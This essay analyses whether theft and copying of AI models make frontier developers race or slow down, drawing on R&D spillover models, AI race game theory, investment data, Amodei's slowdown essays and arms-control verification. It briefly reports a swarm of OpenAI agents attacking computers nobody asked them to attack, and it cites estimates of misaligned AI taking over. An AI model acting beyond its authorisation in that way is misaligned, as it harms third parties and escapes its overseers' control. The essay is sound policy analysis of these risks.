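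If AI research speeds up as Levin expects, a rival could copy every public model as quickly as Chinese companies do now and still fall far behind. Four months is a short lead while models improve gradually, but in Levin's example it is long enough for X to finish one of the two steps to superintelligence.

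## Whether the prospect of being copied reduces investment

The argument for negotiation assumes that developers race less when rivals can copy them. American developers have kept spending while Chinese companies distil their models, which makes that assumption look doubtful. Economists who have studied the effect of copying in other industries give different answers for how much each firm spends on research and for how fast the technology advances.

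### Two firms whose research leaks

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, imagined two firms that make the same product. Each firm first decides how much research to do, x. The research lowers its own cost of making a unit by x. A share β of the result leaks, so it also lowers the rival's cost by βx. Research costs γx²/2, which means that twice as much research costs four times as much.

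The firms then compete by choosing how much to produce. If they sell Q units between them, buyers pay a − bQ for each, and before any research a unit costs A to make. After the research, firm i produces

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

where x_j is the rival's research. That research helps firm i by lowering its costs, but it also makes the rival a stronger competitor. The two effects cancel out when β is one half. If more than half of the result leaks, each firm gains from its rival's research, and if less leaks, each firm loses.

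A firm acting alone ignores its effect on the rival and chooses

x (alone) = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Suppose the firms instead set their research to maximise their combined profit, while still competing for customers. They then add the effect on the rival, 2β − 1, to the firm's own 2 − β, which gives 1 + β:

x (together) = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Cooperation therefore raises research when β is above one half and lowers it when β is below. With b = 1, γ = 2 and a − A = 9, the results are:

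| Share that leaks (β) | Research per firm, alone | Research per firm, together | Fall in unit cost, alone | Fall in unit cost, together | Profit each firm gains by cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57 | 1.13 | 2.57 | 1.13 | 1.86 |
| 0.2 | 2.37 | 1.43 | 2.84 | 1.71 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 | 2.81 | 2.84 | 5.06 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 3.60 | 2.57 | 7.20 | 2.98 |

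Leakage discourages research by firms that act alone. Going from no leakage to complete leakage halves each firm's research and cuts its research spending by three quarters. But the technology advances just as far, with each firm's costs falling by 2.57 in both cases, because under complete leakage a firm gets all of its rival's research as well as its own. With partial leakage, costs fall slightly further.

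Even if copying made AI developers spend less on research, AI might not advance more slowly, because more of the research they did would reach everyone.

### What kind of agreement the firms want

The table also poses a problem for the argument for negotiation, because in this model leakage gives firms a reason to pool their research and speed up, not slow down. Firms whose research doesn't leak gain from agreeing to do less of it, while firms whose research leaks completely gain from agreeing to do nearly three times as much. When half of the research leaks, firms gain nothing by cooperating.

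The secure leader in the earlier payoff example refused to sign because it was certain to win. These firms are equals, so they are more like the two developers with even chances, who would have signed with or without theft.

How much research leaks to rivals depends partly on the kind of research. In an erratum that did not change their main result, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that basic research leaks more than applied development because firms find it harder to keep its benefits to themselves. The same seems true of AI, since developers can protect a finished model better than the ideas behind it. An agreement between rivals whose ideas leak freely might therefore take the form of a joint laboratory.

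However, research in this model is never dangerous, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin find that firms do less of it than would be best for society, even when they cooperate. People who want an AI slowdown believe that AI firms do too much. To include the danger they have in mind, suppose that each unit of research by either firm also causes both firms an expected harm of h.

At β = 0.2, an agreement lowers research at any h, provided the firms would do some research without one. At β = 0.8, it lowers research only if h is above about 1.36, more than half the 2.4 per unit that a firm earns from its first bit of research. With complete leakage, an agreement never lowers research, because the firms already do less separately than they would choose to do together. So danger can make an agreement slow research that it would otherwise speed up, but the danger has to be greater when more leaks.

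### A race in which everything is shared

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a more encouraging result for people who think leaks slow AI development. It models three developers that each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable, during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer wipes out all three.

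The three developers in this model race because each wants the prize and counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the rest falls on its rivals. Gan then supposes that every developer publishes its findings immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer helps to win the prize. All three also work from one shared frontier, and each weighs the whole danger against the whole benefit of arriving sooner. Even without an agreement, they slow down to the pace they would have chosen together.

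| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start helps half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start doesn't help at all | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Developers share every finding at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Theft differs from immediate publication. Gan warns that if a developer publishes its findings late, it has a head start during the delay, and part of the contest returns. Developers may also keep some research private, and the model leaves out foreign rivals who would read what the three developers publish.

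The second row of the table may be closer to the case where theft takes some months. Gan fits the model so that a developer with a one-year head start has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning the prize. In the second row, the same head start gives about 1.6 times the odds. If copying weakened a head start by that much, developers would cut their research sharply even though they still had something to race for.

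These numbers come from one scenario, and Gan takes the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Slowing down reduces the risk only because safety research continues in the meantime. In a version where that research achieves nothing, neither racing nor cooperating developers slow down. Gan also leaves out income from customers and any separate cost of research. Adding the cost would make developers who share everything do even less research, for the same reason that firms in the 1988 model do less when β is 1.

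In both models, if everything leaked at once, developers would have no reason to hurry and so would not need an agreement to slow down. The case for negotiation therefore depends on leakage being partial or delayed, so that developers still race enough to make an agreement worthwhile.

A leak can also make a rival invest more. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability it has found. The warning helps defenders prepare, but a competitor can infer from it that the laboratory is making progress, and may make its next investment sooner. In the model, more advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. A rival that stole a model might learn the same thing and also invest sooner.

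### Belgian firms that could keep secrets

If leakage makes cooperation more attractive, firms that are bad at protecting their results should cooperate more. Cassiman and Veugelers (1999) tested this in *R&D Cooperation and Spillovers*, using data on 411 Belgian manufacturers that had introduced new products or processes between 1990 and 1992. (The *American Economic Review* published a later version in 2002.) The firms rated how well secrecy, complexity and being first to market protected their innovations, and reported whether they had any joint research projects.

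Firms better at protecting their results cooperated more. The overall effect was no longer statistically significant once Cassiman and Veugelers accounted for whether a firm did research continuously, but it remained significant for projects with suppliers and customers. They explain that sensitive information often reaches competitors through shared suppliers and customers, so only firms that can protect it are willing to take part. They note that this goes against most of the theory. They also found some evidence that such projects made it harder for a firm to keep its secrets.

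Only 33 of the 185 firms that cooperated did so with competitors, as AI developers would, and those were too few to analyse separately. The agreements were also to do research together rather than to limit it. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that developers who leak secrets will be the keenest to make agreements. A developer that struggles to keep secrets may fear that any agreement will expose more of them.

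### Spending on AI while others copy

AI companies have kept investing heavily despite the prospect of being copied. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that the four largest American cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. The 2025 figure comes from a Bloomberg column published within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, under a headline saying that DeepSeek had failed to deter the "gamble of the century". OpenAI's spending on research compute roughly doubled in 2025, to $8.3 billion, and Anthropic's grew about 2.7 times, to $4.1 billion.

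These figures show that any effect of copying was too small to stop a boom, though developers might have spent even more if nobody had copied them. Jordan could not explain why investors would fund AGI that thieves were sure to take. There are better answers now than when he asked.

One reason the prospect of being copied may not reduce investment is that most of the money invested in AI buys things a thief cannot copy. Cloud companies spend it mainly on data centres and chips, which they can still use or rent out if someone steals a model. The final training runs for the models OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2025 cost less than a tenth of what each spent on research compute that year.

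A thief also needs hardware to compete for customers. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices when selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. An unreleased model that was among the best for its price might be an exception. The barrier is lower for Chinese companies, which already serve many customers, though a shortage of compute limits them too.

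Developers also earn much of their money before a copy arrives. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. Twelve weeks after its first month on sale, a typical frontier model has lost half its share of revenue, and after a year, 96%. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of the lost share. Some of those rivals may have copied, but a model on this market loses its value quickly either way.

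A rough calculation shows what this means for copying. Suppose a model's share of revenue falls by 7% a week while the market grows as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's own revenue, which roughly tripled or quadrupled in a year. Counting from the end of its first month, the developer then earns between 40% and 50% of the model's lifetime revenue before a copy that appears four months after release. It earns between 65% and 75% before one that appears after seven months. These are about the lags by which open-weight and Chinese models have recently trailed the best American ones. (Buyers with long contracts switch more slowly than OpenRouter's, so a late copy could cost a developer more of their business.)

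Even a short lead is valuable in such a market. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer level with its main rivals has about 27% of the market. A lead of about three and a half months of progress raises that share to 46%, and an equal lag lowers it to 14%. Copying that takes several months therefore leaves most of the commercial reason to race. Theft within days would not, but nobody has seen how investors would respond to that.

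### What investors are paying for

Current income cannot be the whole explanation, however. Zhang and colleagues calculate that in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned enough, after paying to run its models, to cover the value its models and know-how had lost. (OpenAI did, not counting the cost of serving non-paying users.) Investors must have expected later models to earn more.

Much of what a developer gains from building one model helps it build the next. Zhang and colleagues count its data, methods, infrastructure and partly trained models as a separate asset, which loses about 40% to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a single model.

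Someone who distils a model, or even steals its weights, mostly gets an asset that was about to lose its value. Stealing a developer's algorithmic insights does more lasting damage, because they are a large part of what investors are paying for. If the fear of being copied ever reduces investment, investors will more likely be worried about theft of these insights than of weights.

Investors may also doubt that theft will happen, but their spending is poor evidence of such doubt, since they would spend just as much if the other explanations were true. Their response to distillation is easier to interpret, because developers have publicly accused rivals of it and spending has continued.

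Jordan was also puzzled that anyone would pay to develop models and then give them away. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that open-weight models almost certainly don't pay for themselves, and that companies release them because AI has too much investment money, openness brings prestige, regulation is lax, and OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead. Meta promoted open models when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. The essay also predicts that a Chinese company whose models beat Claude and GPT would keep its weights private. If so, companies give models away when they have no lead to lose, which is consistent with developers valuing a lead they can keep.

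### Why a copied developer might run faster

Copying can still hurt the developer that pays for the original. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) gives an example in which the original model has quality 1 and costs 0.6, while a distilled copy has quality 0.5 and costs 0.15. How much users care about quality is spread evenly from not at all to a great deal.

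The copy cuts the share of users who buy the original from 40% to 10%, while 60% buy the copy. The developer loses three quarters of its sales income, not counting what the copier pays for the answers it trains on. The developer can respond by distilling its own model and matching the copy, but after paying to release the smaller model it earns only about 58% of what it did before.

Sen and colleagues hold the quality of the original fixed, so their model does not show whether the developer would invest less in the next one. Lower profits are a reason to invest less, but copying also means that a developer would lose more if it stopped investing.

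Zhang and colleagues estimate that if every developer of closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 41% of its market share a year as open-weight models improved. The gap between the best models and the best open-weight ones roughly halved between early 2024 and spring 2026. If it narrowed by the same amount again, the yearly loss would rise to about 66%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a similar pressure between a leader and a follower. How long the leader could halt and still be ahead depends partly on the spread of its knowledge, and it has to keep advancing to preserve its lead.

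The losses would be smaller if open-weight models improve largely by copying closed ones, because their progress would also slow once there was nothing new to copy. Otherwise, developers of closed models that agreed to stop would lose customers to companies outside the agreement. These developers would have much more reason to sign if the agreement also bound the companies that publish their weights.

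## Whether a larger lead makes its holder careful or unilateral

A developer has commercial reasons to keep racing if rivals can copy its models, but it would not necessarily slow down if they couldn't. Levin and Anthropic think a leader with time to spare could use it for safety. Jordan thinks whoever reached AGI first with perfect security could dominate everyone else, and in the payoff example the secure leader refused to sign. Both views could be right, because a leader can be very careful with its technology and still refuse to share control of it. Game theorists have mostly studied how the size of a lead affects the leader's caution.

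### How a lead pays for precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

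A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The follower then gets about s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s. The leader has to choose a level of safety at which overtaking gains the follower nothing, so that s − Δ = (1 − e)s. This gives

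leader's safety = Δ / e

or 1 if Δ is greater than e. A lead therefore works like a budget for precautions. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival, with e at 0.5, chooses safety of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the rival steals something that halves the gap, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. A leader that was 1.2 ahead could lose half its lead and still afford complete safety.

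Theft can also add competitors, and with more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together. The average risk is 42% with two teams and 67% with five if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, every team knows the others' capabilities, and e is 1.

So far this supports people who want a long and secure lead, but the formula is also compatible with Habryka's view that theft could calm a race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity can be high between states that are not bitter rivals, because losing would badly damage a state's security. A state that expected to copy the winner's AI soon afterwards would have less to fear from losing, which would lower e. If that prospect halved e, and theft during the race halved Δ, leaving the leader less room for precautions, the leader would be exactly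 as careful as before.

### What a safety agreement would be worth

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would in a race. They do not calculate what such an agreement would be worth, but their payoffs make it easy to do. Suppose both teams promise complete safety. The leader still wins and gets 1, and the follower gets 1 − e. With e at 0.5, the results are:

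| Gap (Δ) | Risk of disaster in a race | Leader's gain from agreeing | Follower's gain from agreeing | Follower's gain from then cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

(The last two columns match only because e is one half.)

Closing the gap makes an agreement more valuable to both teams, as supporters of mutual vulnerability expect, but it also gives the follower more reason to break it, as critics expect. A follower that is 0.6 behind can win by cheating only if it accepts a risk of disaster above 60%, which makes cheating worse for it than keeping the agreement. One that is 0.15 behind can win by skimping only slightly on safety. Theft would therefore do more to encourage cooperation if the parties could catch each other cheating.

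A leader that is far ahead gains nothing from this agreement because it already takes every precaution. If it refused to sign, a disaster would be no more likely, but the follower would have no say in how the leader used its AI.

### Races that depend partly on luck

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who called an earlier version of their paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, make the result partly random. If k is a team's score, its chance of winning is

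exp(m k₁) / [exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)]

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A team that is 0.1 ahead after precautions wins 55% of the time if m is 2 and 65% if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one from 2013.

The next table gives the risk of disaster for the example above, calculated from the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues with e again at 0.5.

| Gap (Δ) | Mostly luck (m = 2) | Fairly decisive (m = 6) | The higher score always wins |
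|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 21% | 40% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 30% | 70% |

If luck mostly decides the race, skimping on safety hardly improves a team's chances, so even a team with a close rival takes full precautions, and theft does no harm. Theft does more harm as a small advantage becomes more likely to decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when developers understand how their effort turns into progress, for example when the new technology improves on an existing one. Much recent AI development fits that description, since companies have often improved their models by applying more compute to known methods. A race that depended on an idea nobody had thought of yet would be less decisive. If a small lead in automated research quickly became a large one, as Levin fears, the race would be very decisive.

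Between bitter enemies, a wide gap can be worse than a narrow one. With e at 1 and m at 2, halving the gap from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the risk slightly, from 8% to 6%, because a follower skimps more when it is further behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also finds that the effect depends on enmity. When rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so theft that helped it catch up would be dangerous. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same group's work, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

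### What a thief learns about the gap

By stealing a model, a developer also learns how far behind it is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, such knowledge can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity (e) set to 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, there is no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

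Theft matters here because it can take developers from knowing only their own capability to knowing their rival's as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention espionage that makes secrets impossible to keep as one way this could happen. They find that rivals who learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those who learn they are close skimp on safety to win. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if m is above about 6, and safer if m is below that.

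Their historical examples show both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. In the case of Sputnik, also launched in 1957, better information caused one. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and was in no hurry with its own. Once it saw how advanced its rival was, it sped up and launched a satellite four months later.

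The missile example is less encouraging about how a leader acts once it knows it is ahead. The United States knew by 1961 that it had a tenfold lead, yet it kept building and had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. Building more missiles is not the same as skimping on safety, though, and the United States may have expected the Soviet Union to catch up.

Levin's objection to Habryka applies here too, because stealing a model narrows the gap between the two sides as well as revealing it. Theft is therefore more likely than ordinary spying to leave them close together, which is when knowing the size of the gap is dangerous.

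The thief may also be the only one who knows about the theft. Suppose the leader in the first example doesn't notice it and keeps its safety at 0.6, although the real gap is now 0.15. The follower can win the race by choosing safety just below 0.45, which makes the risk of disaster about 55%. If the leader notices and skimps on safety to stay ahead, the risk is higher, at 70%. A leader that suspects undetected theft has reason to skimp just in case, so good security could make it more careful even if nobody was trying to steal from it.

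### When the loser can cause a disaster too

In both models as described so far, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the overall risk, and find that the more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes. One reason is that the loser usually has lower capability and has skimped more on precautions to keep up. Each side's own precautions also reduce the risk less but slow it down just as much, so it takes fewer. In the simplest case, neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, and enmity is total. If both sides' precautions matter equally in that case, each side takes only half as many as it would in a risky race where only the winner's mattered.

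A thief is this kind of loser because it can run a dangerous model without the leader's safeguards even if it never overtakes the leader. If the thief steals weights, the model may at least keep any acceptable goals the leader gave it, but stolen methods for training more capable models don't offer that benefit.

Security only postpones this problem unless the leader also stops its rivals from building such models themselves. A careful leader that is two years ahead will face a rival with the same capabilities two years later. To remain safe, the leader has to persuade the rival to be careful, defend itself against the rival's AI, or prevent the rival from building it.

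### Three months or three years

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance that AI with the wrong goals takes over at around 40%. He would put it at perhaps 20% if Anthropic were three months ahead and spent a small part of its effort on building powerful AI more carefully. He thinks the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, though he gives no number and does not expect this to happen.

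These are one person's judgments, but they suggest why the size of the lead matters. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by between four and nine months, which is closer to Greenblatt's short lead than to his long one. Theft of a frontier American model would shorten the American lead further. Greenblatt doubts that either country can get a meaningful lead without far better security.

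A leader with more compute than its rival could also use as much as the rival does on making AI more capable and put the rest into safety. Greenblatt thinks this would allow a moderate slowdown, but less than one might hope. If AI were doing all the AI research, progress might be so fast that using only a fifth or a tenth of the compute on capabilities would not add much time.

He notes that poor security exposes both sides, since the United States can steal Chinese models too. If everyone could steal, the United States might keep up without spending anything on AI progress. This is the best argument that mutual vulnerability encourages restraint, but it holds only if someone else builds models worth stealing.

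### What Anthropic's chief executive says he would do with a lead

The models assume that a leader wants to avoid disaster. Amodei, whose company is ahead or nearly so, has said publicly how he would use a lead. His September 2026 essay called for slower progress, but according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), it also said any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries. Amodei wrote that if they slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. To protect the lead, he wanted AI companies to have better security, as well as the chip controls and action against distillation that Anthropic already favoured.

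This is close to what the 2013 model predicts, in which a leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows and no more. Amodei had reasoned similarly in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, where he said the United States had to stay ahead of China partly because "if we're not ahead, there's this racing dynamic".

In November Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legal speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage that it can take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supported three bills meant to hold China back.

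In September, Amodei gave two reasons for his call for a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. Neither reason was fear of theft, so the essays don't support the claim that developers seek agreements because they cannot keep their advances. Amodei treats theft and copying as threats to the lead that would allow a slowdown.

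They are also only weak evidence for the opposite claim. Anthropic does not have a secure lead, so Amodei is describing what he would do in a position he has never been in. In September the only step Anthropic took alone was to let in outside evaluators, and the slowdown itself was to come through coordination. In November Amodei announced further voluntary steps towards the rules he wanted Congress to pass.

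Anthropic's past sacrifices are better evidence than Amodei's promises. Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it, but says it doesn't always. He also thinks it is racing to superintelligence in order to influence how others behave. Amodei admits part of this, saying that being in front gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices and also speeds up the field.

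### Who decides what to do with a lead

A company's restraint would not bind its government. Within days of the September essay, President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), Leicht argues that a slowdown needs the government's agreement, because the government would have to let companies coordinate and stop any of them from defecting. He thinks almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer kept going.

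The White House has since shifted its position slightly. Later in September, it issued an accord that Amodei says advocates steps on evaluators similar to his own. But a leader gives up much less by accepting outside evaluation than by slowing down, so the accord shows little about how Washington would use a secure lead.

The leader's caution also depends on its rival's behaviour. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may be more anxious than autocracies to avoid a disaster. But in their model, a democracy takes fewer safety precautions when its rival is an autocracy than when it is another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to skimp on them. Amodei expects Chinese projects to take risks that American companies avoid. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and adds that American companies do not reliably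 avoid those risks either. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", but Singer thinks its position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### The case that a secure leader would seek dominance

In both race models, any victory without a disaster counts as a success. A leader that builds AI safely and then uses it to rule its rivals gets 1, the best possible payoff. The rivals get 1 − e, which is no better for them than a disaster if e is 1. So even when the models show that a larger lead makes a leader more careful, they don't show that anyone else should want the leader to have that lead.

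In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI would be "the ruler of the world". Amodei fears that China could "militarily dominate democracies" if it were ahead, for example with drones controlled by AI. If he is right, an American leader could dominate China in the same way. Anthropic wants democracies to have a commanding lead by 2028. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and whether the United States would still control AI that powerful.

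Even a leader that cared only about safety might act unilaterally. Suppose it has a two-year lead and knows that a less careful rival will eventually build an equally dangerous system. It could offer the rival an agreement, but it would have to trust the rival to keep it. If its AI could disable the rival's data centres, force might look safer. The terms it could get would also improve every month it stayed ahead, so it could always find a reason to negotiate later. A leader that expected a spy to steal its advantage next month would have much less reason to wait.

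Greenblatt sees a similar danger in Amodei's earlier writing. He reads it as implying that democracies should use overwhelming power from AI to undermine authoritarian governments and need not offer them deals. He argues that this encourages those governments to race harder and makes mutually beneficial agreements less likely. Amodei's later call for coordination with China partly answers this, but a government that expects the side that is ahead to eventually overthrow it has little reason to accept a slowdown that preserves that side's lead.

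The danger depends on how much power a lead gives. If Fearon is right that AI would not end nuclear deterrence, a leader two years ahead might be unable to dominate a nuclear power without unacceptable losses. It would then have to coexist with its rivals, which would make negotiating more attractive. A leader might also have to share its plans with allies, courts or voters who opposed using force. Those limits would be weakest if a few people controlled the AI in secret, which strict security tends to bring about. Levin's combination of strong security and transparency is meant to protect the model from theft without hiding what its owners do with it.

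## Whether an agreement can be checked and enforced among parties that leak

Levin admits that the two things he asks of developers, strong security and openness about what they have built, can conflict. If a developer has terrible security and a model that can do nearly all the work of training new ones, it has good reason not to announce the model immediately. States negotiating over weapons face a similar conflict when they consider letting in inspectors.

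### Why states rarely agree to inspections

States seldom agree to limit weapons, even though limits would save both sides money and close enough inspection would catch anyone who cheated. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the other things inspectors see. Someone who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspection therefore has to be close enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection does both, the two sides cannot make a deal.

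In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another watches. In each period, cheating succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the other state detects it with probability τ. The state keeps the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the total the agreement saves the two sides, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheater gains from having the weapon, k is the cost of trying to build it, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one. The left side is what a cheater expects to lose when the agreement ends, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

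Coe and Vaynman don't discuss AI, but theft would affect two of these quantities. A cheater that can steal its rivals' latest work will succeed sooner, which raises λ. If its rivals can steal what it builds, it gains less from cheating, which lowers G. For example, suppose everything in dispute is worth 10, and that without an agreement the two sides end up in a conflict that leaves the inspecting side with 6 and the other with 1.5. The agreement then saves 2.5. With δ at 0.9 and k at 0.1, their conditions give:

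| Who can steal | λ | G | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating | Most that inspections can add to the inspecting side's 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 5 | 19% | 1.6 |
| Only the cheater | 40% | 5 | 59% | 0.6 |
| The cheater and its rivals | 40% | 4 | 33% | 1.0 |

When only the cheater can steal, inspectors have to see more but can safely learn less. Theft by its rivals undoes part of that. (Inspections that weaken the inspected side would need somewhat higher chances of detection than these.)

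Coe and Vaynman find that two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. Their historical cases show how rarely that condition holds. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and only inspectors could have kept track of that. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise of protection.

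Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA, which was trying to help overthrow him, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union did better in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. It later proposed inspecting a single production site, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

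### What an inspector could take from an AI developer

Large data centres are slow to build and hard to hide, so two governments could probably use satellites and spies to check a limit on their number. The chips that serve customers can also train a banned model, so someone would have to look inside the data centres to check a limit on training or on AI systems doing AI research.

Better security could make that more acceptable, but it would protect weights much better than insights. Suppose inspectors put their own computer in a data centre to rerun a random sample of its work, and the developer limits that computer's output to 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, copying a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years, but sending a hundred-word description of a new training method would take about five seconds, and an inspector could also remember the method without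 sending anything.

The closest equivalent to the missile sensor would be a device that reports only whether a developer has kept the rules. Neither side would trust a device the other had built alone, so they would have to design it together or let each other examine it thoroughly.

A developer whose rivals already steal everything has little technology left to protect from inspectors. Inspection most threatens a developer that still has valuable secrets but isn't sure it can keep them, which roughly describes OpenAI and Anthropic today. Even a developer with no technical secrets left might refuse inspection, as Iraq did, if inspectors could learn how to attack it.

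### Stealing a model to check on a rival

Habryka thinks rivals could check on each other by stealing each other's models, and history gives this some support. In Coe and Vaynman's account, most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could watch without the other's help. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks later produced the SALT I agreement because satellites had made it possible to count missiles. A developer that keeps out every spy is harder to check, and may have to accept inspectors to get a deal.

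However, the thief also gets the model's abilities, as Levin objected. The evidence also comes late, because it shows what a rival has finished training, while enforcing a limit on training requires catching a breach during the run. And the thief may be unable to use the evidence, because if it publicly accuses its rival of cheating, the rival may work out how it knew and fix the security flaw.

Levin also thought companies would probably underestimate how close their rivals were to superintelligence, just as they underestimated how close they were themselves. A stolen model might then alarm a company into speeding up, as Sputnik had alarmed the United States. Habryka agreed that countries were probably underestimating AI at the time, but thought they might overreact later, as he believed they had with COVID.

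Spies who learned how many chips a rival had and what it was training would have most of the information needed to check an agreement, without stealing the model's weights.

### Supervised access to a rival's model

Supervised access to a rival's model could replace theft only if the rival could show that the answers came from the model it named, that the model was performing at full strength, and that the rival had no stronger model elsewhere. One commenter in Habryka's thread hoped that tools from OpenMined, a group that works on outside access to AI systems, would help. Habryka's instinct was that it would be hard to build enough confidence without leaking information.

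Cryptographers have since made progress on showing which model gave an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a developer commits to a model in advance and then proves that this model produced each answer. Proofs of this type can keep the weights secret, and Anthropic suggests they could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

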